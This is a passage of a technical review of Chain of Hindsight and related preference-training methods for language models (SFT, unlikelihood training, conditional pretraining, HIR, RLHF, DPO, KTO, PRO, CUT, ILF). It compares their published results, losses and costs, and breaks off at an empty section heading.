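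The theory predicts the 49.8% for SFT on all data, since a model that imitates both answers equally should not favour either. But its ROUGE score is barely above that of the pretrained model. SFT on preferred answers gained 4.64 points from half of the same data, and a model can learn the style of a Reddit summary from rejected examples too. It is hard to see why adding the rejected half would erase nearly all of that gain, unless those summaries are far less like the human-written ones or something went wrong in the run.

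Unlikelihood training scored below the pretrained model on both measures. Its dialogue accuracy was 41.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the method explicitly trained the model to make rejected dialogues less probable. Liu and colleagues also report that it lowered the average on general language tasks, whereas SFT on all data did little harm to that average. Unlikelihood training seems to have damaged the model, and either version of the objective could have been responsible.

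### What human labelers preferred

ROUGE is a poor guide to what people like, so the human evaluation should count for more. Liu and colleagues hired English-speaking labelers through an outside platform and showed them an output from CoH beside one from a competing method. For each criterion, the labelers chose the better output or marked the two as equal. The criteria for summaries were accuracy (whether the summary matches the post), coherence (whether it reads well by itself) and coverage (whether it includes the important information).

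For dialogues, labelers judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The guidance for "helpful" lists active listening, open-mindedness, empathy and respect, and then whether the conversation leads to tangible solutions. It doesn't include factual accuracy, so a warm but incorrect reply could be rated as helpful.

Live conversations would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues reused dialogues that people had rated well. They kept the human's messages and replaced each of the chatbot's turns with a new reply from the model under test, which saw the human's messages and its own earlier replies. The human's later messages still answer the original chatbot, so they may not fit the new replies. For example, suppose someone asked how to mend a bicycle tyre, the original chatbot asked whether they had a patch kit, and they typed "Yes, a small one." If the new model had suggested a repair shop instead,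 that answer would make no sense, and the model's next reply would be hard to judge. Both models in a comparison have this problem, so it doesn't obviously favour either, though it probably produces more ties.

The final version of the paper reports 75 labelers and the following averages over the criteria.

| Comparison | CoH better | Rival better | Equal | CoH's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
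| Summaries, against SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 61% |
| Summaries, against conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.1% | 59% |
| Dialogues, against SFT | 39.4% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 67% |
| Dialogues, against conditional SFT | 36.8% | 22.1% | 41.1% | 62% |

CoH wins every comparison. As with the automatic scores, most of its advantage over SFT remains against conditional SFT, which also uses labels and the rejected answers. The margin falls from 15.8 points to 12.7 for summaries and from 20.3 to 14.7 for dialogues. How certain these results are depends on the number of judgments. With 500 per comparison, a margin of 15.8 points would have a standard error of about 3.7, so it would be clearly above zero but not clearly above 12.7.

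The early preprints report a different evaluation and mention 15 labelers instead of 75. Against SFT, CoH won on summaries by 44.9% to 27.2%, close to the later figures. On dialogue it won by 27.6% to 16.1%, with 56.3% of the judgments neutral. That margin is 11.5 points, compared with 20.3 in the later version, so anyone who quotes the dialogue percentages should say which version they come from. Some other results, such as those for dialogue against the pretrained model, are identical in both versions.

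The preprint also breaks the summary judgments down by criterion.

| Summaries, CoH against SFT | CoH better | SFT better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.9% | 29.5% | 32.6% |
| Coherence | 52.7% | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Coverage | 44.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |

Most of CoH's lead comes from coherence, where its margin is 31 points, compared with 13.6 for coverage and 8.4 for accuracy. Labelers found the CoH summaries much easier to read but only somewhat more faithful to the post. That is still an improvement, and readability may well be what models mostly learn from preference data, but one would expect a larger gain in accuracy from a method whose stated aim is to identify and correct errors.

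Length could also affect the results. The paper's appendix has four pairs of sample summaries comparing CoH with the pretrained GPT-J, and the CoH summary is longer in three of them. In one, about a confused beginner at the gym, CoH's summary is 98 words long and GPT-J's is 37. A longer summary will cover more, and the published percentages don't adjust for length. In the fourth pair, the CoH summary is shorter, and better for it. Half of GPT-J's summary of a burglary is about the "vulnerability and unpredictability of life", while CoH's summary reports that the consoles are gone.

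### Smaller models, general benchmarks and Koala

On summaries, Liu and colleagues found that CoH did slightly worse than SFT with their smaller models and better with the larger ones. This agrees with the theory of return-conditioned learning, in which a conditional model may need to be larger. A small model uses part of its limited capacity to learn to write bad summaries, which users won't request. The trend is encouraging for anyone with a large model, but CoH overtook SFT somewhere below six billion parameters, and its advantage may not keep growing with size.

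Fine-tuning on preferences can also reduce a model's general ability, an effect researchers call an *alignment tax*. Liu and colleagues tested for it on 22 standard language tasks, with zero, one, or several worked examples in the prompt.

| Average over 22 tasks | GPT-J | SFT | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One example | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| Several examples | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

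SFT shows almost no alignment tax in these tests, although Liu and colleagues conclude that CoH suffers less from it than SFT does. SFT loses 0.06 points in the first test, ties in the second and gains in the third. CoH gains 0.35 points in the first test, but only 0.07 if we leave out WSC, a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, where its score rises from 36.5 to 42.8. Neither method seems to have done any harm on these tasks, which is about what one would expect when both kept training on the Pile.

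Koala is a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Its training was plain SFT, but on answers from a far stronger model than those that generated most of the open preference data. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA on the open preference data with SFT, conditional SFT and CoH, and had people compare the answers with Koala's on held-out ShareGPT questions. CoH was level with Koala, while SFT and conditional SFT were considerably worse. Adding the ShareGPT conversations to CoH's training data, as positive examples only, made it slightly better than Koala.

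If this holds up, it is the best result for CoH over its supervised rivals. The questions came from the same source as Koala's training data, so any bias in the test would have favoured Koala. SFT and conditional SFT used the same preference data as CoH and fell well short. The developer would have gained about as much by arranging weak models' answers in contrasting pairs as by copying ChatGPT. That is a large effect for a change in formatting, and it is surprising given CoH's modest margins over conditional SFT in the main evaluation. It would be worth having an independent group collect a few thousand judgments before anyone relies on the result.

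### Labelling bad text during pretraining

Liu and colleagues designed CoH and ran all of these comparisons themselves. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a much more systematic study, provides outside evidence on one part of the method, the label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared ways to handle bad text during pretraining. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using several objectives that correspond closely to the methods above.

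Ordinary pretraining trains the model to imitate all the text, like SFT on all data. Filtering resembles SFT on preferred answers, since it discards documents that score below a threshold and repeats the rest until the model has trained on as many tokens as in ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training uses the $\log(1-p)$ form. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code, and at inference the developer starts the text with the "good" marker. Two other objectives come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-likelihood of each segment by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the segment's score. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score from $R$. The weights in both are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate bad text, but less strongly.

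Automatic tools supplied the scores instead of people. The scores penalised offensive language in one task, personal information such as names and phone numbers in another, and breaches of PEP8, the Python style guide, in the third.

The model with conditional training had an average offensive-language score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the model with ordinary pretraining. Conditional training was the only objective that gave one of the best trade-offs between avoiding bad text and staying close to GPT-3 on all three tasks. Korbak and colleagues used closeness to GPT-3 as a stand-in for general ability. Conditional training also performed about as well as ordinary pretraining on most language tests. Filtering came first or second at avoiding bad text and beat conditional training on code style, but it ended up furthest from GPT-3 on two of the three tasks. The two regression methods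 improved behaviour only slightly.

The results of unlikelihood training varied widely by task. It greatly reduced offensive language, and on that task it resisted hostile prompts better than any other method. But the same model had very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, so the training seems to have reduced its general ability. On personal information, unlikelihood training barely improved behaviour and was the least robust method. These results make the failure in the CoH preprint more believable, whichever formula the code used.

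The study supports labels over filtering, but for a reason that applies only partly to CoH. A model trained from scratch has to learn English from its training text, and it can learn grammar and facts about as well from a rude document as from a polite one, so filtering out rude documents discards a lot of useful training data. GPT-J was already pretrained on the Pile, so it had much less to learn from a rejected summary. This may be why adding labels to SFT raised ROUGE by only 0.64 points.

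The labels were also better than those from preference pairs. A classifier gives a sentence the same score every time, so its labels never conflict as those from pairs can. Each sentence also had its own label, which Korbak and colleagues found worked substantially better than one label per document. This also gives the labels an advantage in the comparison with filtering, which was applied to whole documents. Even a model with 124 million parameters could learn to use these labels, so the weakness of CoH in small models may be partly due to noisy labels as well as model size.

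Korbak and colleagues then tested whether it was enough to introduce the labels at fine-tuning, as CoH and conditional SFT do. For personal information, conditional training from the start gave a score of 0.0013. Switching from ordinary training to training with feedback after half of the tokens gave 0.0018, and switching after 90% gave 0.0023. Both of these runs used feedback for a far larger share of training than normal fine-tuning does. The gap was wider when Korbak and colleagues attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT wrote to provoke bad output. In each new round, InstructGPT used earlier prompts as examples, favouring those that had worked. The model trained on labels throughout took ten rounds to become as leaky as the fine-tuned model was after one, but it got worse in every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

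However, filtering and both regression methods matched or beat conditional training at writing working code, and conditional training produced somewhat less varied samples than ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues cite later work on Google's PaLM 2 that got good results on offensive language with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining text, so the idea wasn't limited to small experimental models. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, presents such training as a direct way to condition a model on evidence about human preferences. None of this tests what is new in CoH, because the marked sentences in a document follow one another and don't answer the same prompt.

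### Relabelling wrong answers to reasoning problems

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) in the same month as the first CoH preprint, and the two papers share an author, Pieter Abbeel. In HIR, the model answers a question and a script checks the answer. HIR then rewrites the instruction to fit the result, as in Hindsight Experience Replay, so a wrong answer is paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. The model trains on these relabelled examples, answers more questions, and repeats the process. HIR is in effect conditional SFT on the model's own answers, one at a time.

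The natural comparison is with Final-Answer RL, which, despite its name, trains the model to imitate only the correct answers. When labels record correctness, conditioning on them has the same ideal target in theory as Final-Answer RL, so comparing the two is another test of whether labelled failures help a model learn from limited data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-large, a fairly small Google model, separately on each of 12 reasoning tasks.

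| Task | Untrained | Correct answers supplied | Final-Answer RL | HIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 shuffled objects | 29.3 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking 5 shuffled objects | 15.6 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 61.2 |
| Tracking 7 shuffled objects | 6.6 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 42.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 26.8 | 64.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |

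HIR beats Final-Answer RL by 11.5 points on average, and more than half of the total gain comes from tracking five and seven objects. Labelled failures would seem to help here, because the untrained model gets only 6.6% of the seven-object questions right. A method that keeps only correct answers therefore starts with very little training data, while HIR can also use the wrong answers.

The results with supplied answers contradict this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the correct answer to every training question, reached 13.4% on seven objects and 17.0% on five, about the same as guessing among seven or five options. More correct answers evidently weren't enough, so a shortage of them can't be the main reason Final-Answer RL failed. Something else in HIR must have made the model improve.

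There are several candidates, because HIR does more than relabel. It trains on partial answers too, smooths the labels, and adds an entropy term to keep the model from settling on one kind of answer too early. It also has a contrastive loss, which rewards the model when an answer is much more probable under its own instruction than under another. For one question with a "correct" and a "wrong" instruction, the loss on a correct answer $y$ is

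$$-\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{correct})}{p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{correct}) + p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{wrong})}$$

This loss directly increases the difference between the model's distributions of good and bad answers. Plain conditional SFT teaches the model both distributions but has no term that separates them, so the model has to learn how they differ implicitly.

Zhang and colleagues removed three of these extras in turn on three tasks. Without the entropy term, HIR's score fell from 90.3 to 47.2 on geometric shapes and from 91.7 to 48.3 on a logic task with three objects. Final-Answer RL, which discards failures, scored 66.7 and 86.7 on the same tasks, so HIR beat it there only with the entropy term. Without label smoothing, the logic score fell to 23.3, below the untrained model's 33.3. The results also vary oddly with model size. A smaller version of FLAN-T5 trained with HIR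 scored 68.3 on tracking seven objects, well above the larger model's 42.6, but only 36.8 on tracking five.

With swings this large, an 11-point average lead reflects how the methods were tuned more than the effect of training on wrong answers. A more informative run would keep the entropy term, the smoothing and the partial answers, but train only on correct answers.

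## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization

Liu and colleagues proposed CoH as a replacement for RLHF. In their human evaluation, it beat a PPO-trained RLHF model on both summaries and dialogues, but that RLHF model seems to have been little better than SFT. When another group tested CoH, it scored below SFT, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO).

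### The 2023 result against RLHF

The evaluation used the same side-by-side protocol as the comparisons with supervised methods.

| Criterion | CoH better | RLHF better | Equal | CoH's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: accuracy | 38.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 55% |
| Summaries: coherence | 47.9% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 60% |
| Summaries: coverage | 49.2% | 28.9% | 21.9% | 63% |
| Summaries: average | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% | 60% |
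| Dialogues: helpfulness | 33.4% | 25.8% | 40.8% | 56% |
| Dialogues: harmlessness | 40.3% | 20.9% | 38.8% | 66% |
| Dialogues: average | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.8% | 61% |

CoH leads on every criterion. Its lead is narrowest on the accuracy of summaries and the helpfulness of dialogues, and widest on harmlessness.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of CoH with only good-or-bad labels instead of the longer feedback phrases. Labelers preferred its summaries to RLHF's by 42.4% to 32.1%. When labelers compared it with full CoH, they rated 74.3% of the pairs equal and preferred full CoH by 15.1% to 10.6%. Varied wording made little difference to how people judged summaries, although it seemed very important for dialogue accuracy in the early preprints.

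### The strength of the RLHF baseline

Liu and colleagues built the RLHF model themselves, and write that they tuned PPO and the reward model for the best possible results. They don't report how accurately the reward model predicted human choices, or how far PPO moved the language model from the reference model. Both figures matter because, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the language model learns, and Stiennon and colleagues found that their summaries got worse when PPO moved the model too far.

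Labelers compared CoH with several models, so the published percentages allow an indirect check of how RLHF compares with SFT. Leaving out ties, labelers preferred CoH's summaries to SFT's by odds of 1.56 to 1, and to RLHF's by 1.47 to 1. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is commonly used to train reward models, dividing the first figure by the second gives RLHF odds of 1.06 to 1 against SFT, a win rate of between 51% and 52%. The same method puts RLHF very slightly behind conditional SFT on summaries, and gives it a win rate of about 57% against SFT on dialogues.

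RLHF can do much better than this on Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reported win rates against human-written summaries of 61% for RLHF and 43% for the larger supervised model. The same calculation gives RLHF a win rate of about 67% against the supervised model. That model was perhaps easier to beat, since it had learned from human-written summaries and not from preferred answers. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that further SFT on preferred answers did not significantly improve a GPT-J model that had already learned to summarise. In their small human study, people preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's 57% of the time.

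The RLHF model in the CoH evaluation had probably gained little from PPO, at least on summaries. Rafailov and colleagues similarly couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model trained on the HH dialogues beat the base model of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Such failures support Liu and colleagues' complaint that PPO is hard to get working, and they give small teams a good reason to want something simpler. They also mean that beating one small team's PPO model is weak evidence about how a method compares with RLHF done well.

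CoH also scored highest on the two automatic measures, with RLHF second, but neither measure is well suited to evaluating an RLHF model. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE is no better than chance at ranking such a model's summaries.

The dialogue test requires a language model to compare replies. In RLHF, however, the reward model learns to compare replies, while PPO trains the language model to write them. The language model's probabilities are a poor substitute for reward scores because they also depend on how probable each text was before training. A common but mediocre reply can therefore be more probable than a rare, excellent one. Dividing each reply's probability by its probability under the reference model removes this effect, and DPO uses that ratio.

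### How DPO works

DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023, three months after the first CoH preprint. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, here with its normalising factor $Z(x)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

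Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which isn't practical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the reward-model loss, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only language models:

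$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implied reward, $\hat r_\theta$, is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. The predicted probability of the human choice reaches 88% when the preferred answer's implied reward is two points higher than the other's. To reach that gap with $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Over a 50-token answer, this is a change of only 0.4 nats per token.

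For each pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The part in square brackets raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma$ scales this change. It is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer's implied reward is two points higher than the preferred answer's, and falls to 0.12 if it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

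DPO also avoids the problem that unlikelihood training has with shared words. The two answers about the tides open with the same six words in the same context, so the contributions of those words to the bracket cancel exactly. The training signal therefore starts at "Moon's" or "Earth's", the word that makes one answer better.

DPO makes the rejected answer "Wind pushing on the sea." less probable after the question alone. CoH, if both answers count in its loss, instead makes it more probable after the question and the label "Bad:". No term in the CoH loss directly lowers the bad answer's probability after "Good:". That probability falls only if the model learns to give other answers after "Good:" and doesn't confuse the two labels.

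A weakness of DPO is that training can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less probable. Its loss depends only on the gap between their implied rewards, so the loss still decreases if the rejected answer's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that no labeler has judged.

The two methods also have different target distributions. In the three-answer example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and labelers now choose between them using the reward model's noisy rule.

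| Ideal result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| CoH, asked for "good" | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

A developer can make DPO's effect stronger by lowering $\beta$, while CoH can at most double an answer's probability. DPO's lack of a limit can also be a problem. If labelers always preferred C to B and B to A, widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers would always lower the DPO loss a little further, so training would push the probabilities of A and B towards zero until the developer stopped it.

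Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR with GPT-J, the main base model of the CoH experiments. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On HH dialogues, with Pythia 2.8B, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

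DPO did better on both tasks than SFT on the preferred answers, which has the same ideal target as CoH. These tests did not include CoH itself, which might have done better than SFT.

### Memory, computation and data

CoH is simpler to run than RLHF, but DPO has most of the same advantages.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the final training stage | Four | Two | One |
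| New answers sampled during training | Yes | No | No |
| Can use prompts without labelled answers | Yes | No | No |
| Quality label needed in the prompt at use | No | No | Yes |

DPO's second network is the reference model. Because the stored answers never change, a developer can compute its probabilities for them once and then unload it. Sampling answers during training is a heavier burden than running the reference model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute the slowness of RLHF largely to this sampling.

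Liu and colleagues list long sequences as a limitation of CoH, particularly with several pieces of feedback. For pairs, however, joining the answers can take less computation than DPO. For a 400-token Reddit post with two 40-token summaries, the joined sequence contains the post only once and has 480 tokens, plus a few for the labels. DPO processes the post with each summary separately, which takes 880 tokens for the model in training and another 880 for the reference model.

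The saving in computation disappears if the software writes each pair in all four default forms, two single answers and two joined sequences. The four forms total 1,840 tokens. A training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as computing probabilities alone, so the four forms need about 1.6 times as much computation as one DPO pass over the same pair.

The ordinary text mixed into CoH training adds far more computation. In the final version of the paper, Liu and colleagues use batches of 512 for the human feedback data and 2,048 for the pretraining data. If the sequences are equally long, four-fifths of the text that a CoH model processes in training contains no preferences. A team that already has a pretraining set-up can manage this, but CoH takes a good deal more compute than SFT without the extra text.

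RLHF trains the model on answers sampled from it during training, so it can correct the model's current mistakes. CoH and DPO train on stored answers, whose mistakes the model may no longer make. However, RLHF's reward model becomes less reliable as the model's answers change.

DPO works best when the reference model wrote the stored answers. If the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers so that it at least writes similar text, a step that CoH does not have.

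Training on stored answers does not necessarily make a model worse on unfamiliar material. Rafailov and colleagues tested models trained on Reddit posts by having them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, even though PPO had also trained on additional Reddit posts without labels.

The methods also differ in the labels they accept. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, while CoH's single-answer sequences can include an answer that someone has rated on its own. Such ratings are often easier to collect than comparisons, and CoH can use them without a reward model.

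### An independent test of CoH

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B with CoH and several other methods on about 161,000 pairs of HH dialogues. Their own method, PRO, works on rankings of any length. It trains the model to give the best answer a higher probability per token than all the others, then the second-best a higher probability than those below it, and so on.

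Two further experiments added a third answer to each pair, either from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or from ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the three answers, and a different one scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 100.

| Method | Original pairs | With an Alpaca answer | With a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
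| CoH | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

CoH scored lowest on all three datasets. It was 3.8 points behind SFT on the original pairs, and 10.5 and 8.3 points behind on the longer rankings. After training on the original pairs, it scored 45.5 on the harmlessness prompts, lower than LLaMA without fine-tuning (51.2). Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found CoH's widest lead over RLHF on harmlessness.

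On the original pairs, CoH had the highest BLEU score, at 24.1, compared with 21.8 for SFT. BLEU, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a reference text. CoH's replies therefore shared the most wording with the reference replies, but they got the lowest preference scores of any fine-tuned model. Similarity to the reference wording, rather than better quality, could also explain part of CoH's lead on ROUGE in the 2023 experiments.

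The baseline may not have been a fair version of CoH. Song and colleagues describe it in one sentence, saying that it uses prompts to make the model distinguish the most preferred answer from the least preferred. They don't mention past-token masking or the loss on ordinary text, or say how many templates they used. In the early preprints, leaving out either the ordinary text or the varied templates badly hurt CoH. Song and colleagues also list a sequence length of 512 tokens, which a long conversation with two answers could exceed.

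Their PPO model was also weak, gaining only 0.1 points over SFT on the original pairs, and people did not judge CoH's replies. But SFT was presumably also trained without ordinary text or masking, and it still beat CoH comfortably. If CoH needs ordinary text and masking to beat SFT, they explain part of the 2023 results.

### Labels in the text and labels in the loss

Other groups have tested conditional SFT, which uses quality labels without a second answer in the context, so their results are only indirect evidence about CoH.

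Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional SFT with DPO and a simplified PPO. This PPO trains on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. It therefore uses the same information as conditional SFT, but puts the labels in the loss rather than in the text. The models were Pythia, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama, from 7 to 30 billion. The training data combined HH with two other preference datasets, OpenAssistant and SHP.

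GPT-4 compared each model's answers with held-out answers of the kind used for SFT. DPO and the simplified PPO matched or beat conditional SFT at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Only the two largest Llama models, when trained with DPO or the simplified PPO, won at least half of their comparisons.

Up to seven billion parameters, preference training brought almost no gain over SFT by any of the methods. GPT-J has six billion, so CoH's lead over SFT at that size is surprising. (Rafailov and colleagues did get clear gains with models this small, so the threshold must depend on the data and the set-up.)

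The comparison may have put conditional SFT at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used DPO's default learning rate for every method, and they report that their own method, KTO, works best at a rate two to ten times higher. Conditional SFT may also have needed a higher rate.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses the same data as conditional SFT: single answers, each marked as desirable or undesirable. With the default settings, it minimises the average of $1 - v(x, y)$, where

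$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The baseline $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. Training pushes desirable answers above this baseline and undesirable ones below it. When an answer is far on the wrong side, the loss flattens and the example has little effect. This helps if the label is a mistake, as many preference labels are, but the model may also fail to learn from examples that are correct but difficult. DPO instead weights most heavily the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

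KTO matched or beat DPO at model sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data and every direct comparison. The model still beat the version trained with DPO. With a good loss, a model can evidently learn well from single answers labeled good or bad. Two answers to the same prompt may still help CoH, but a model can learn from rejected answers without them.

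Labels can also be written criticism. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) included a baseline called Hindsight, which trains a model to reproduce an answer given the prompt and a written judgment of that answer. They trained LLaMA2-13b, which had only been pretrained, and its chat version on 1,317 judged answers. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those from an older OpenAI model, and the table gives the win rates.

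| Method | LLaMA2-13b | LLaMA2-chat-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| Hindsight | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| DPO on original and improved answers | 3.1% | 83.2% |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% |

Hindsight helped the pretrained model a little and badly damaged the chat model. However, the 1,317 answers included no satisfactory ones with positive judgments, so the model learned to write flawed answers that matched criticism. These conditions were much harsher than those in Chain of Hindsight, where each pair always has a better answer for contrast.

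On a summarisation task whose data included satisfactory answers, Hindsight raised the pretrained model's ROUGE score from 10.9 to 35.3, while the DPO variant scored 10.8.

Xu and colleagues' method, CUT, adds a second loss term on flawed answers. It computes each token's probability twice, once with the true criticism in the prompt and once with false praise. If a token is much more probable with the criticism, CUT treats it as part of the error and applies an unlikelihood loss to it. It trains the model to predict the remaining tokens as usual.

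Without the loss term that penalises faulty words, the chat model scored exactly the same as Hindsight on the two tests that Xu and colleagues report for that version. Training failed to converge when they penalised every token of a flawed answer. The labels were most useful when they helped to find the faulty words and the loss then made those words less probable. CoH doesn't use its loss to make faulty words less probable.

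### Preference methods since 2023

In late 2023, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* listed CoH beside DPO and several ranking losses as ways to learn from pairs. DPO has since become its own research topic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* presents it as a way to learn from preferences with something close to supervised training.

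*MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and cites its robustness when the numbers of good and bad examples are unequal. All these methods use the labels in the loss, and the finished model needs no quality label in its prompt.

Research papers and textbooks are an imperfect guide to how companies train their largest models. At least one of these models, Google's PaLM 2, was trained on text that included quality markers. It is unclear whether any recent commercial model was trained on pairs of competing answers joined in one sequence, as in CoH.

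## Written feedback and newly sampled answers

A CoH model learns from stock phrases and a fixed collection of answers. Liu and colleagues listed better written feedback and training on new answers as future work, and other researchers have since tried both. Most of the measured gains so far come from training on newly sampled answers. Written criticism seems to help when it identifies where an answer went wrong, but there is little evidence that it works better than a score when it is used only as a label.

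### Varied phrases and bare labels

CoH's own test of wording is inconclusive. Labelers rated most summaries from full CoH and the version with bare labels as equal. Among the rest, full CoH, which uses longer phrases, leads by 15.1% to 10.6% in the paper's table but by 14.1% to 11.6% in its text. Both pairs add up to 25.7%, so a percentage point was probably moved between the two sides by mistake. The discrepancy matters because the lead is small. If there were 500 judgments, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so a lead of 4.5 points would be about two standard errors and a lead of 2.5 about one.

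Even a clear win would be little evidence about written criticism, because Liu and colleagues used templates to generate the phrases from ratings and collected no open-ended comments. A template can turn a task and a rating into a phrase like "a good summary", but it can't produce a comment like "the summary doesn't mention that the couple has already separated", because the rating doesn't include what needs fixing.

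### Comments that produce a corrected answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used criticism written by people in a method they call Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A model summarises a Reddit post, and a person describes the summary's most important shortcoming. A second model uses the post, the summary and the comment to write five revised summaries. The second model is then prompted to judge whether each revision incorporates the feedback, and the revision with the highest probability of "Yes" is kept. Finally, a model is trained to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

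The comment doesn't appear in the final training text, so the finished model needs no label in its prompt. The model also never trains on the flawed summary. In effect, ILF is SFT on corrected answers, and it works only if the second model can act on a comment. In a test that asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time.

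Choosing among the revisions was hard. People preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

With up to 5,000 comments, ILF matched or beat fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Scheurer and colleagues had to bring back a reward model to reach the quality of the human-written summaries. They drew 64 summaries from the ILF model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, and people preferred the result to the human-written summary about 50.8% of the time. Combining comments with preference pairs worked better than using either alone. In a concurrent paper led by Angelica Chen, the same group also reported strong results for ILF on writing code.

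### Comments that stay in the prompt

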